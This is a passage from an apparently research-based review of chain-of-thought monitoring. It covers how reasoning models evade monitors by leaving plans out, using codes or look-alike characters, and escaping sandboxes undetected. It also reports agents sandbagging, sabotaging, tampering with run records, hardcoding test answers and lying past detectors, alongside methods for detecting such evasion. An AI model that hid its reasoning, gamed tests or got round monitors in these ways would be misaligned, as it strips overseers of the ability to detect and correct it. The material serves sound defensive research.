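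Model size has a clearer effect. The March study found that larger models in two open families had somewhat more control, though the gains tapered off. Developers want size, better prediction and instruction training for other reasons, which is why Pachocki and colleagues expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning. They also call both proxies imperfect.

### Training that keeps the reasoning informative

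Neither proxy measures whether a monitor can tell what a model is doing. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes an attempt to measure this directly, with 13 evaluations in 24 environments. The full paper, *Monitoring Monitorability* by Guan, Wang and colleagues, defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict a specified property of an agent's actions.

The evaluations establish what the model did in three ways. Some change one thing in the prompt and test whether the monitor can find the reason for the resulting change in behaviour. For example, a model gets cybersecurity questions with a warning that developers will not deploy it if they discover it has advanced knowledge of the subject. If its accuracy drops, its reasoning should show it choosing wrong answers on purpose. Other evaluations use mathematics or physics problems with only a few possible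 routes to the answer, and ask the monitor which route the model took. The rest use situations where the outcome reveals the behaviour, such as an impossible coding task in which any program that passes the tests must have tampered with them.

Guan and colleagues scored the monitors by g-mean², on which random guessing gets 0.25. Most reasoning models were fairly easy to monitor, though not perfectly, and longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. A monitor that read only the reasoning did much better than one that read only the actions and final answers. When the team trained models with a direct penalty on their chains of thought, the evaluations detected the damage, which is some evidence that good scores are meaningful.

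OpenAI also tracked monitorability through two of its large reinforcement learning runs, and found that it rose in the early steps and then changed little. A reward for correct answers favours whatever reasoning helps produce them, and if nothing penalizes the text, training doesn't push the model to hide that reasoning. OpenAI cautioned that these were only two data points and that much larger runs could turn out differently.

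The results for pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text before any reinforcement learning, were less reassuring. The researchers trained a family of models whose pretraining compute varied by a factor of about 100, gave them all the same reinforcement learning tasks and compared them at equal levels of capability. A smaller model that reasoned at length could often match a larger one that reasoned briefly, and it was easier to monitor. But using the smaller model takes more computation and sometimes gives slightly weaker performance, which OpenAI calls a "monitorability tax". Because the team trained each model only once, some of the differences could be due to chance.

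This makes the fall in monitorability between 2025 and 2026 easier to reconcile with OpenAI's earlier evaluations. Those evaluations did not show that reinforcement learning at the scale of the time reduced monitorability, but they suggested that larger pretrained models would write down less of the reasoning they need. The November study pointed to pretraining and architecture as causes for the same reason.

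Earlier work had reported that monitorability improves early in training with verifiable rewards (reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check), without anyone aiming for it. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* tested this across several model families and kinds of training data, and found that the improvement depends strongly on the data. Varied data and instruction-following data were critical. Improvements in monitorability were unrelated to improvements in reasoning ability.

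More worryingly, the study attributes the gains in monitorability mainly to less random responses and greater attention to the prompt, not to models relying more on what they had written. Reasoning text can therefore become a better guide to a model's behaviour even though the model needs it no more than before. A monitor would work well on such a model until something discouraged the revealing parts of its reasoning. The model could then drop those parts with little effect on what it does, as in the right-hand column of the table above. A high monitorability score in the absence of pressure is therefore weak evidence of how much a model would have to change to evade a monitor.

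Instruction-following data helped make reasoning more informative in this study, but it could also teach a model to control its reasoning when asked.

### From instructed tests to ordinary use

Evasion has become much easier in tests where researchers ask a model to evade a monitor. Forkast reports that when prompts told the models to evade oversight, a monitor that read only their reasoning caught nearly all of Sol's misbehaviour but less than 11 percent of Astra's. Controllability alone may not explain so large a drop. If Astra could evade the monitor only by leaving something out of its reasoning, and managed this 60.9 percent of the time, the monitor would still catch about 39 percent of its misbehaviour. The comparison is rough because the tests differ, but it is consistent with Astra often having no plan to leave out because it never needed to write one.

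OpenAI's account of Astra in its September 2026 safety overview is consistent with this. OpenAI says that Astra has more control over its reasoning than Sol and is less likely to put incriminating information in it. When the company pushed Astra to evade monitors, the model could deliberately underperform on evaluations without detection, and it sometimes got past internal monitors while carrying out sabotage tasks. The change OpenAI found in Astra's reasoning was omission, the smallest edit available. The company saw no evidence of steganographic reasoning, which is hidden inside ordinary, seemingly unrelated text and is hard for most models to learn.

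AISI also tested whether agents could get past a monitor that saw only their actions. The agents tried to escape from simulated sandboxes, isolated environments that restrict what a program can reach. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without triggering an alert in 45 percent of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. The newest model in the test, code-named DERWENT, did so in 32 percent. AISI has not revealed the model's developer.

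The 45 percent figure excludes runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused to try, which made up 64 percent of all runs. The model escaped undetected in about 16 percent of all runs. The 45 percent figure is the better measure of what the model can do once it tries, while the 16 percent figure is closer to what an operator who gave it the same instructions would see. AISI also tested a pre-release version with its safeguards turned off.

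The monitor still caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions. An agent with a 90 percent chance of getting each suspicious step past a monitor would complete a three-step escape unnoticed 73 percent of the time, but a 20-step escape only 12 percent of the time. 凤凰网科技 reports that AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially for misbehaviour that is hard to hide or requires long reasoning. AISI sees no sign that the decline will reverse by itself.

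*Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) drew on 25 expert interviews to assess how oversight was likely to change. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026) reported that many of the properties that make agents monitorable were weakening, some of them faster than the institute had expected.

None of these tests measures how often models hide misbehaviour without being asked. A model can behave quite differently when the prompt contains no such instruction. It could omit something 60.9 percent of the time when told to and never omit it otherwise. AISI limits its finding about omission to models that received explicit instructions, and gives no rate for ordinary use. Following a rule about lowercase letters is even less like concealing a motive, and OpenAI acknowledged that an ideal test would use models that pursue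 bad goals of their own accord.

Some evidence suggests that models adjust what they write with less prompting than that. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning once they learned that a monitor was watching, although nobody had told them to hide anything. Models may also suspect they are being watched without being told. In 96 percent of runs in one pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that an evaluator was reading its chain of thought. However, a model can write less without concealing misbehaviour, and one that openly discusses its evaluator still gives the monitor useful information.

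However, in the clearest cases of misbehaviour outside instructed tests, the agents' reasoning remained transparent, even when OpenAI's agents tried to tamper with records of their own runs and to weaken monitoring of the company's internal workloads. METR found no evidence that agents had successfully tampered with their reasoning. It is encouraging that such capable agents left their misbehaviour visible in their reasoning, but these are the cases that someone noticed, and an agent that left its plan out of its reasoning would have been less likely to be caught.

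## Where should oversight look for each kind of change?

Where a developer should look depends on the kind of change the pressure produced. An agent that leaves its plan to cheat out of its reasoning still has to carry the plan out, so the files it changes may show what it did. If an agent starts reasoning in a private code, the evidence is in the reasoning text, which stops resembling what the agent used to write. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what a system is doing from its actions, outputs and other available evidence, which covers both cases. It also warns that researchers have a poor understanding of how well many monitoring techniques work.

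| What changed | Where to look | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A few words or a sentence | Runs that score just below the threshold, the meaning of the text, cases where monitors disagree | The revealing part may be missing altogether |
| The strategy or the way of writing | Whatever has become much more or less common than in a reference model | Harmless changes also raise alarms |
| The link between reasoning and action | Files, test results, internal states, and what the agent does after someone alters its reasoning | Someone has to know what the right outcome was |

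The rows overlap, because dropping one telltale sentence can be a small edit and also break the link between the reasoning and the action.

### Just below the threshold

Suppose a monitor scores runs from 0 to 10 and flags those that score 7 or more. If training penalizes only flagged runs, a policy gains nothing by getting its score below 6, so runs with the smallest successful edits should cluster at 6. A developer can check for this by comparing scores before and after training. If, out of 10,000 runs, the number scoring 7 falls from 250 to 10 while the number scoring 6 rises from 300 to 520, many of the runs that used to be flagged have probably moved down by one point. If training had made them honest, they would more likely have spread across the low scores, where honest runs usually fall. Reading 50 of the runs that score 6 should show which happened.

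This works less well with a graded penalty, which keeps pushing scores down even after they fall below the threshold. It also fails when the model removes the evidence completely. In Anwar, Bakker and colleagues' coding experiment, the evasive model's reasoning gave the correct formula for converting degrees to radians, but its program returned stored answers for the two inputs in the visible tests. If a monitor reads only the reasoning, nothing in that text justifies even a middling score.

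### Judging what the text means

A list of forbidden strings is the easiest monitor to evade with a small edit. Skaf and colleagues' model evaded a list of about seventy synonyms by replacing a character with a look-alike. Converting look-alike characters and odd spacing to a standard form before checking the text would defeat that substitution with little computation, but it would not catch a nickname or an arbitrary symbol. A language model that judges the meaning of a passage can often identify what a nickname refers to, and it may infer a symbol's meaning from context.

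*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* distinguishes two ways such a judge can still go wrong. An information gap means the monitor cannot extract something the text contains, for example because it can't read the code. Elicitation error means the monitor doesn't use the best possible rule for turning what it reads into a verdict, perhaps because its instructions describe the wrong kind of misbehaviour. A developer can reduce the information gap with a more capable monitor, and elicitation error with better instructions or labelled examples. Neither remedy helps if the reasoning carries no information about the output.

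Paraphrasing tests whether the exact wording matters. A second model rewrites the reasoning in its own words, and the agent continues from the new version. If the agent then does much worse, the original wording may have carried something that the paraphrase lost.

Anthropic uses a more elaborate version to look for codes that a model learned during reinforcement learning. It collects the trained model's reasoning, paraphrases it, and fine-tunes the base model separately on the original and paraphrased text. If the base model performs better after training on the originals, that counts as evidence of a code. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* that this test can miss a code that survives paraphrasing, or one that the base model fails to learn from a limited number of examples. The test can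 also raise a false alarm if the paraphraser drops a genuine reasoning step or produces text that is harder to learn from.

### Comparing monitors that make different mistakes

A second monitor is most useful if it catches what the first one misses. Suppose two monitors each catch 80 percent of misbehaviour, and we flag a run when either one does. Together they catch 96 percent if their misses are independent, but still only 80 percent if they miss the same runs. If each also flags 5 percent of harmless runs, and those false alarms are independent, together they flag nearly 10 percent of harmless runs.

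Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues built nine tasks for comparing ways of analysing a chain of thought. Most of the tasks involve predicting an agent's next actions, detecting the effect of an intervention, or identifying statistical properties of a run. The researchers chose tasks on which a GPT-5.2 monitor did poorly with unfamiliar kinds of data. On such data, probes and TF-IDF often did better than language models given instructions or a few examples. TF-IDF is a decades-old method that counts words and gives more weight to those that are rare in other texts.

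A classifier built on word counts learns from labelled cases which words matter, including some that no reader would find suspicious. A policy that has learned to satisfy a language model monitor may never have been under pressure to change those words. Runs on which the classifier and the language model disagree strongly are therefore worth a reviewer's time, even if neither is reliable enough to use alone.

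### Measuring what a text hides

Looking for odd wording will not find a code that passes as ordinary text. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues suggest measuring who can make use of the text. They compare the model that wrote it, which they call the receiver because it reads its own notes, with a sentinel, a trusted model of similar ability that doesn't know the code. Both models attempt a task with and without the text, and neither may write any reasoning of its own. A reader's gain is its accuracy with the text minus its accuracy without it, and

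normalized gap = 1 − (sentinel's gain ÷ receiver's gain).

The result is 0 if the sentinel gets as much from the text as the receiver, and 1 if it gets nothing.

The researchers trained one model to track a coin using four codewords, two for each side. The model's notes raised its own accuracy by 52 percentage points. The same notes raised the accuracy of a sentinel that knew none of the codewords by about 4 points, a gap of 0.92. A sentinel that knew two of the four gained 37 points, a gap of 0.29. The number of unknown codewords would not have predicted the 0.29 gap, because another pairing in which the sentinel was also missing two codewords had a gap of 0.70.

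In a more realistic test, they fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 2,000 to 6,000 examples of reasoning in a cipher. The model wrote programs with a hidden backdoor, and the readers had to recover the secret input that triggers it. The gap grew with more fine-tuning. It was smaller for sentinels based on GPT-4.1 than for those based on GPT-5, so a closely related model may read a model's code better than a stronger model from another generation.

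Whether an audit detects hidden content can depend heavily on the task it uses. In one experiment, a cipher scrambled words but left numbers readable. The gap for predicting the answer stayed near zero because the numbers were enough to predict it, but the gap for detecting whether the text mentioned being evaluated rose sharply. An auditor who checked only the first task would have concluded that the text hid nothing.

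A mismatch in ability can also distort the result. When the sentinel was a much smaller model and the cipher covered few words, the gap was negative because the smaller model gained more from reading the other model's reasoning. A sentinel that is less able to use the text would instead create a gap even when nothing was hidden. Repeating the measurement with several sentinels helps to distinguish hidden information from a weak sentinel. A model that detects signs of an audit could also shrink the gap by deliberately failing the task, and the measure misses hidden information that the model uses only later.

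The gap can also guide a defence. Giving a sentinel more time to think about the coin notes reduced the gap, and the sentinel more often worked out the code explicitly. The researchers also trained a small paraphraser, rewarding it for closing the gap and penalizing it whenever the receiver's answer changed. It almost eliminated the gap by making the notes readable to the sentinel, which a paraphraser trained only to preserve the answer and help with the task did not do. The first paraphraser in effect translated the code, whereas an ordinary one may just destroy it, but this result covers only a very simple task and a code available during training.

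Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues also repeated the loan experiment from *MONA*, in which a model conveyed an applicant's nationality through the tone of a summary. Their model got about 90 percent of decisions right, compared with the 70 percent possible from the applicants' finances alone. Yet the gap was not positive on either task. A model that had never seen the trick predicted the loan decision from the summary just as well, with 88 percent accuracy. When the task was to name the nationality, the summary helped neither model.

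This result is correct by the researchers' definition, since any capable reader can pick up the tone. But an overseer could not learn from it whether nationality affects loans. Changing the nationality on the application, as Farquhar and colleagues did, is a better test of that. The repetition also did not reach the later stage of training, when the original model's signal became more private.

### Drift from a reference model

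A new strategy or way of writing is easiest to see by comparing the new model with a reference model, usually the base model or the last version that people examined closely. A developer gives both models the same prompts and compares their outputs. To estimate the KL divergence, they sample an output y from the new model, compute ln π(y) − ln π₀(y), and average this over many samples. They can also track the new model's average output length, the share of its text in each language, and the text's perplexity under the reference model.

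Each statistic detects a different kind of drift. The share of text in each language would reveal a switch to French at once. Perplexity catches gibberish but misses fluent text, as the work on adversarial strings showed. Length is a poor guide to whether reasoning remains useful to a monitor. When Anwar, Bakker and colleagues rewarded the model that hid product defects for writing more, its average chain of thought tripled from 124 to 374 tokens, but the monitor's recall stayed at 39 percent. Training another model for informative reasoning shortened its reasoning on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, from 482 to 429 tokens, but one monitor's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on safe and unsafe cases) rose from 64 to 75 percent.

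Averages also hide rare changes. *RL-Obfuscation* (2025) trained a model to evade a probe only when a trigger appeared in the input. A comparison on ordinary prompts could show almost no difference between that model and its predecessor. Developers should calculate drift separately for each kind of task and read the runs with the most drift, though this won't help if the trigger never appears.

A simple way to find what has changed is to count words, phrases, commands and types of action, rank them by how much more common they have become, and read examples from the top of the list. The models in *RL-Obfuscation* produced certain tokens much more often than the original model, which this ranking should reveal. A command that appears in 5 of 5,000 reference runs and 100 of 5,000 new ones has become 20 times as common and is worth checking. But if a developer compares 20,000 phrases using a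 test that gives a false alarm one time in 1,000, about 20 will stand out by chance.

The bottom of the ranking is just as useful, because it shows what has become rare. In the earlier invented example, a coding agent announced in 24 of 100 runs that it would change a test, but never announced this after training. The missing sentence is obvious across 100 transcripts, though no single transcript looks odd. The count can't show whether the agent also stopped cheating.

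In theory, a message can be hidden so that no statistical test can detect it, because the resulting text has exactly the same distribution as innocent text. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues add that nobody knows the distribution of innocent reasoning, since collecting innocent examples would require already being able to recognize them. Using an earlier version of the same model as the reference avoids that problem because it measures only change, but it cannot reveal a habit that the earlier version already had.

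### How many alarms are real?

Suppose a drift alarm has a recall of 80 percent and a false-positive rate of 1 percent, and a developer applies it to 100,000 runs, 50 of which involve misbehaviour. The alarm catches 40 of the 50 but also flags about 1,000 of the other 99,950 runs, so only 40 of its roughly 1,040 flags are correct.

| Alarm | Real flags | False flags | Share of flags that are real |
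|---|---|---|---|
| 80% recall, 1% false positives | 40 | 1,000 | 3.8% |
| 100% recall, 1% false positives | 50 | 1,000 | 4.8% |
| 80% recall, 0.1% false positives | 40 | 100 | 29% |

When misbehaviour is this rare, catching every case barely raises the share of flags that are correct, but cutting false positives tenfold raises it greatly.

Even the first alarm is useful if someone reads the runs it flags. A reviewer who reads 100 randomly chosen runs has a 5 percent chance of seeing any misbehaviour, compared with about 98 percent for one who reads 100 flagged runs. The alarm would work badly for blocking runs automatically, because it would stop 25 harmless runs for every one that misbehaves.

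If a second check confirms 90 percent of the real flags and clears 99 percent of the false ones, 36 real and 10 false flags remain. This only works if the second check uses different evidence from the first. An unusual but legitimate task might cause a model's text to drift and also make its actions look suspicious. If such tasks meant that the second check cleared only 80 percent of the false flags, 200 would remain alongside the 36 real ones.

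Monitors also look better in experiments than they would in use because misbehaviour is rarer in use. After Anwar, Bakker and colleagues trained their evasive coding model to write informative reasoning, the monitor flagged 477 programs, of which 369 (77 percent) were cheats. But more than a quarter of all the programs were cheats. With the same average recall of 37.4 percent and false-positive rate of 3.9 percent, a monitor checking 100,000 runs, 50 of them bad, would raise about 19 correct flags and 3,900 false ones.

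A monitor's recall also depends on the attacks used to test it. UK AISI's *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026) describes tests of one monitor on invented examples of harmful agent activity. The monitor missed between 0.2 and 23 percent of the successful attacks, depending on how the testers generated them. Out of 50 bad runs, it would almost certainly miss none at the lower rate and would miss 11 or 12 at the higher rate. Since nobody can be sure which examples resemble what a deployed agent would do, a developer should treat any stated recall as a range.

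### Checking actions and outcomes

Reading more of an agent's reasoning, or reading it more carefully, doesn't help if the reasoning no longer predicts what the agent does. In the *Science News* article *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch*, Brodsky (2026) reports that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue. Pachocki and colleagues expect reasoning to become harder to monitor, and they name actions and internal states as other places to look.

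Actions alone are a weaker source of evidence than informative reasoning. Baker and colleagues found that their monitor's recall fell from 95 to 60 percent without the reasoning. Overseers can avoid some of that loss by checking results instead of judging whether each command seems suspicious. Software can do this without relying on the agent's written reasoning, by comparing a test file before and after a run, running a program on inputs the agent has never seen, or keeping a log that the agent cannot edit.

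But outcome checks often give their verdicts late. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues describe blocking an agent's actions before they cause harm as a core purpose of monitoring, and a file comparison at the end of a run cannot do that. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* also found that supervising only outputs can make the reasoning less revealing, so outcome checks lose some of their advantage if developers feed the verdicts back into the reward.

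Most real tasks have no simple test of whether the agent cheated, so researchers build tasks that have one, called honeypots. In the coding task from the *Obfuscation Atlas*, the model earns its reward by passing a test it can see, and the researchers hide other tests from it. A program that hardcodes the expected answer passes the visible test but fails the hidden ones. The developer can therefore count the cheats and calculate a monitor's recall, which is the share of them it catches.

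The label is imperfect because an honest program with a bug can also pass the visible tests and fail the others. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues used the same kind of label, then used a language model to check which of the supposed cheats were deliberate. It classified 59 of 60 programs that checked for a particular test input as deliberate. Other supposed cheats included more honest mistakes, which there was no reason for the monitor to flag. Counting only the deliberate cheats raised the monitor's recall from 37.4 to 42.9 percent. A capable agent may also recognize a honeypot and behave well, which better labelling cannot fix.

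### Altering the reasoning

A more direct test of the link is to edit the reasoning and see whether the action changes. Take the agent that changes a test in 30 percent of runs regardless of what it writes. A researcher could replace its plan to repair the program with a plan to change the test, then let it continue. If it now changes the test in 90 percent of runs, the text affects what it does. If the rate stays at 30 percent, a monitor should ignore the plan.

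Anwar, Bakker and colleagues ran a test of this kind by swapping reasoning between their coding models. The evasive model wrote fully correct programs for 12 percent of tasks when it continued from its own reasoning, and for 47.6 percent when it continued from the retrained models' reasoning. So reasoning influenced its programs, even though its own reasoning often didn't match them.

An action can therefore depend on the reasoning without matching it, so a good test measures both dependence and agreement. The researchers measured dependence by cutting the reasoning short and seeing how the likely outcomes changed, and agreement by asking a language model whether the output matched the reasoning. Training for informative reasoning improved both measures on the coding and customer-support tasks. On benchmarks of harmful requests, dependence did not improve, but fewer partial chains of thought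 contained a plan to comply that the model then dropped, which by itself makes monitoring easier.

The test is harder to interpret when the action stays the same. The model may have computed its answer internally without needing the text, or it may have ignored an edit that looked out of place. Trying several edits, including some in the model's own style, helps distinguish these two explanations.

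### Looking at internal states

A model's activations may contain information that it is cheating even when its written reasoning does not. *When Monitors Fail, the Model Still Knows*, a study from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, tested this on open models, using a reward that combined task success with approval from a monitor that read the reasoning. According to the study, researchers had previously demonstrated the obfuscation that such a reward can produce only on closed company systems.

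The study used two coding environments. The model could earn the reward honestly in one, which was based on a collection of short exercises called Mostly Basic Programming Problems, but only by cheating in the other, Largest Island. The models learned to write innocent-looking reasoning while continuing to cheat, and the monitor that read this text no longer caught them. Linear probes, which add up activations with a learned weight for each, still had high recall when applied to the activations behind that reasoning.

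The exercises are the more informative test. When cheating is the only way to earn the reward, a probe could score well just by detecting success, but when an honest route is available, it has to distinguish honest success from cheating. When cheating is rare, high recall is useful only if the probe also raises very few false alarms.

The study also found that cheating separated the activations behind the reasoning from those behind the answer. A probe that works on one set may therefore need separate testing on the other.

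*Linear probes rely on textual evidence* reports less encouraging results for probes that detect deliberate underperformance, flattery and bias. It measures them by AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen misbehaving case above a randomly chosen innocent one, so guessing scores 0.5. When the researchers filtered out text that revealed the behaviour, such as instructions or reasoning, AUROC fell by between 8 and 38 points. They also trained models to misbehave without mentioning it. On these models, the probes scored 0.58 for bias and 0.51 for deliberate underperformance, compared with 0.74 and 0.89 in unfiltered tests.

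These results do not necessarily conflict with the ICML study. The two studies covered different behaviours, and a model's activations can contain information that a particular probe has not learned to detect. But the results make it risky to assume that a probe will catch whatever a text monitor misses, because if both depend on the same revealing sentence, removing it defeats both.

Probes can also stop working when nobody is trying to evade them. In *The Probe Went Silent*, a blog post about *The Obfuscation Atlas*, bigsnarfdude (2026) highlights a case where deception probes built on other kinds of data fell from 0.991 to 0.376 on the same measure after the model was trained on a coding task with no probe penalty. A score below 0.5 means the probes rated honest cases as more deceptive than deceptive ones more often than not. Developers should therefore test a probe again after each round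 of training, on cases where they know the right answer. A model can also learn to evade probes once training penalizes what they flag, as *The Obfuscation Atlas* and *RL-Obfuscation* both show.

### Making the reasoning informative again

The checks so far accept the model's reasoning as it is. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues' reward for informative reasoning is meant to repair it. The reward estimates the mutual information between reasoning and output. For a prompt X, reasoning Z and output O, this is

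I(O; Z | X) = H(O | X) − H(O | X, Z),

where H is the remaining uncertainty about the output. If a model writes one of two programs equally often and its reasoning always shows which is coming, the mutual information is ln 2, or 0.69 nats. If the reasoning gives no clue, it is zero.

The reward is calculated without a monitor, using the model's own probabilities to measure how well a chain of thought predicts the output. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues see this as a way to avoid training against a monitor, since the model has no particular monitor to evade. The reward also requires no labels for misbehaviour, which is useful because developers can't list in advance everything they may want to detect. Earlier researchers directly rewarded models when a monitor judged them correctly, but the gains were limited and inconsistent.

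The method had two other parts. It focused on the least informative reasoning, and it penalized changing which outputs follow a given chain of thought. The table shows what each part contributed in the coding experiment.

| Version | Recall | False positives | Correct programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasive model | 1.4% | 2.9% | 11.2% |
| Full method | 37.4% | 3.9% | 48.6% |
| Without the focus on the least informative reasoning | 47.7% | 13.8% | 34.0% |
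| Without the penalty on changed outputs | 54.5% | 20.1% | 20.7% |

The two simpler versions had higher recall than the full method, but they wrongly flagged far more programs and produced fewer correct ones. Since misbehaviour is usually rare, the full method's low false-positive rate matters more than the extra recall.

The monitor caught a larger share of the same kind of cheat on the same problems after retraining, because the models' reasoning now often stated that the program handled only the test cases. To check whether recall had risen simply because the retrained models cheated in ways that were easier to spot, the researchers looked only at problems on which both the evasive model and the retrained models cheated. Recall was 37.8 percent for the retrained models and below 2 percent for the evasive model. They then looked only at programs that checked for a visible test's input,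 which made up 97 percent of the evasive model's cheats. Recall was 42.4 percent for the retrained models and again below 2 percent for the evasive model.

The training also helped probes. On HarmBench, the balanced accuracy of a probe that predicted unsafe answers rose from 71 to 80 percent. Nobody had deliberately degraded this model's reasoning, so the method may be useful before anything has gone wrong.

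The monitor missed every cheat on one exercise, which asked for the smallest number in a list. The five retrained models wrote 20 programs for it, of which 14 were correct and six were cheats. In a published example, the reasoning describes the ordinary method, but the program looks up the two lists from the visible tests. Comparing the program with its reasoning would expose that cheat, as would running the program on a third list. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues have not yet established how well the gains hold up under further training or against a model that adapts to evade detection. They expect both questions to matter more as models learn to work without written reasoning.

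## Should a monitor be used in training or kept only for checking?

A developer whose monitor flags misbehaviour will usually want to train the misbehaviour away, and the quickest way is to subtract reward for each flag. Some safety researchers think developers should never do this with a monitor that reads a model's reasoning or internal states.

### The selection argument and a reply

The objection to training against a monitor predates most of the experiments. Yudkowsky (2022), in *AGI Ruin*, argued that training against a detector of bad thoughts partly favours better thoughts and partly bad thoughts that are harder to detect. He wrote, "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." Mowshowitz (2025), in *The Most Forbidden Technique*, turned this into a rule that developers may train on a model's final output, but never on how the model reached it or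 on the tools they use to find that out, because they need those tools to notice misbehaviour.

We can't tell from the argument how much the pressure will improve the model's behaviour and how much it will improve its hiding. In the invented coding tasks earlier, the same monitor and filter reduced cheating when honest solutions were common and increased it when they were rare. Fewer flags could therefore mean less cheating or better hiding, but training against a monitor doesn't always make a model worse.

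Nanda (2026) replies in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* that all training optimizes some imperfect proxy for good behaviour. Developers already reward answers that look good to a judge, and he sees no reason in principle to allow that but forbid training on internal states. He adds that training generally finds the easiest way to do well, so the monitor has to be very robust if a model can do well only by breaking it. If the model can also do well honestly, breaking the monitor only has to be harder than learning the honest way.

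*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, a 2026 post that develops this reply, says developers should decide which proxies to train on and which to reserve for evaluation. It cites a scheme by Kaufmann and colleagues for predicting which kinds of training on reasoning do damage. A reward for readable reasoning may be compatible with a reward for passing tests, but a penalty for planning to cheat conflicts with the test reward whenever cheating passes the tests. Kaufmann and colleagues found that conflicting rewards made reasoning harder to monitor, although models also had difficulty satisfying both rewards.

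In a comment on Nanda's post, Bronson Schoen objected that the rule protects a detector that training has not touched. Developers who train on behaviour can still check the model's reasoning and, if that fails, its internal states. If they train on internal states and the bad signs disappear, they may have nothing left to check. Nanda answered that there are many ways to read internal states, and that one may keep working after another breaks. Whether he is right is an empirical question, and it matters to anyone who wants to use some monitors in training and reserve others for checking.

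### How much does a pass tell a developer?

In *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, MacDermott (2025) argues that using a detector to choose among finished models differs in kind from training against it. In his example, 10 percent of a developer's training methods produce an aligned model, meaning one that has the aims its developers intended. A test passes 90 percent of aligned models and fails 90 percent of misaligned ones.

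Suppose the developer trains 1,000 models and runs the test only at the end. Of the 100 aligned models, 90 pass, and so do 90 of the 900 misaligned ones. A pass raises the chance that a model is aligned from 10 to 50 percent. Now suppose the test is part of the reward, and a misaligned model can learn to pass it through a tiny change in its weights. If all 1,000 models pass, the chance that a passing model is aligned is still 10 percent.

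MacDermott admits that the second result is a guess about how training would go, while the first follows from the set-up. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to his post, points out that training on a test might also make more models aligned. It uses Bayes' rule in the form

odds of alignment after a pass = odds before the test × (aligned pass rate ÷ misaligned pass rate).

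Training on the test can push the ratio in brackets down to 1 and still come out ahead if it raises the odds enough.

| Use of the test | Aligned before the test | Aligned models that pass | Misaligned models that pass | Aligned among passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only at the end | 10% | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| In training, which reforms no misaligned models | 10% | 100% | 100% | 10% |
| In training, which reforms a third of them | 40% | 100% | 100% | 40% |
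| In training, which reforms two thirds of them | 70% | 100% | 100% | 70% |

With these numbers, training on the test is better only if it reforms more than 400 of the 900 misaligned models. A developer with no other test couldn't tell which of the last three rows applied.

Holding the test back also requires more training runs. Only 18 percent of models pass, so the developer needs between five and six runs on average to get one that does, and has only a 45 percent chance of getting one within three. According to the reply, a company with a budget for one run may have to accept a model that fails. In that case, it should care mostly about how likely training is to produce an aligned model.

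MacDermott's calculation also assumes that runs are independent and succeed at a known rate, but runs at one company share data and ideas. Suppose it is equally likely that 2 percent or 18 percent of the company's methods work. A model that passes on the first attempt still has a 50 percent chance of being aligned, but one that passes after five failures has only a 40 percent chance, because the failures suggest that the methods are poor.

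A weak test helps little even when a developer keeps it out of training. If 1 percent of models are aligned and they pass twice as often as the others, a model that passes has about a 2 percent chance of being aligned. But if 10 percent of models are aligned and they pass each of two tests nine times as often as the others, a model that passes both has a 90 percent chance of being aligned, provided the tests' errors are independent.

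### Training with a lie detector

Researchers can measure how often training on a detector produces honesty. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) built a data set of 65,000 conversations, each with a truthful answer and a lie that contradicted facts given earlier in the conversation. They used their detector, a probe on the original model's activations, to label training data, and did not subtract reward directly when it flagged an answer.

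The researchers simulated two reviewers, a low-cost one who preferred the lies and an expert who preferred the truth but saw only the answers that the detector flagged. An unflagged lie scored 2 points, the truth 1 and a flagged lie −1. When these scores were converted into preferences, an unflagged lie beat the truth in about 73 percent of comparisons and a flagged lie did so in about 12 percent. The highest-scoring policy was therefore to tell lies that the detector missed.

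Cundy and Gleave trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on these preferences in two ways. In reinforcement learning, the model wrote its own answers, and a reward model fitted to the preferences scored them. In direct preference optimization (DPO), the model learned from the fixed pairs without writing any answers during training. The table shows three of the trained policies, each tested on 100 prompts. The original model lied in about 22 percent of its answers.

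| Training method | Detector's recall | Answers that were lies |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 95% | 8% |
| Reinforcement learning | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

With reinforcement learning, the lying rate changed abruptly with the detector's recall. Policies lied more than 85 percent of the time when recall was below about 70 percent, and were mostly honest when it was above 90 percent. With DPO, the lying rate rose gradually as recall fell, and stayed under 25 percent at realistic levels of recall.

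Cundy and Gleave attribute the difference to exploration. In reinforcement learning, the model tries eight answers to each question and learns which of its lies score well, whereas DPO shows it one lie and one truthful answer. *RL's Razor* found that training on a model's own samples keeps it close to the base model in KL divergence. But here the model also found the gaps in the detector through its own samples, so a method that limits this distance can still be worse for honesty.

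### Does staying close to the base model prevent evasion?

The KL penalty in these runs measured distance from a reference model, which was the original model fine-tuned on the preferred answers. When the detector's recall was about 70 percent, policies trained with a weak penalty (β below 0.05) told unflagged lies in about 90 percent of answers, and strengthening the penalty pushed lying toward zero. The strength of the penalty mattered much less when recall was about 90 percent.

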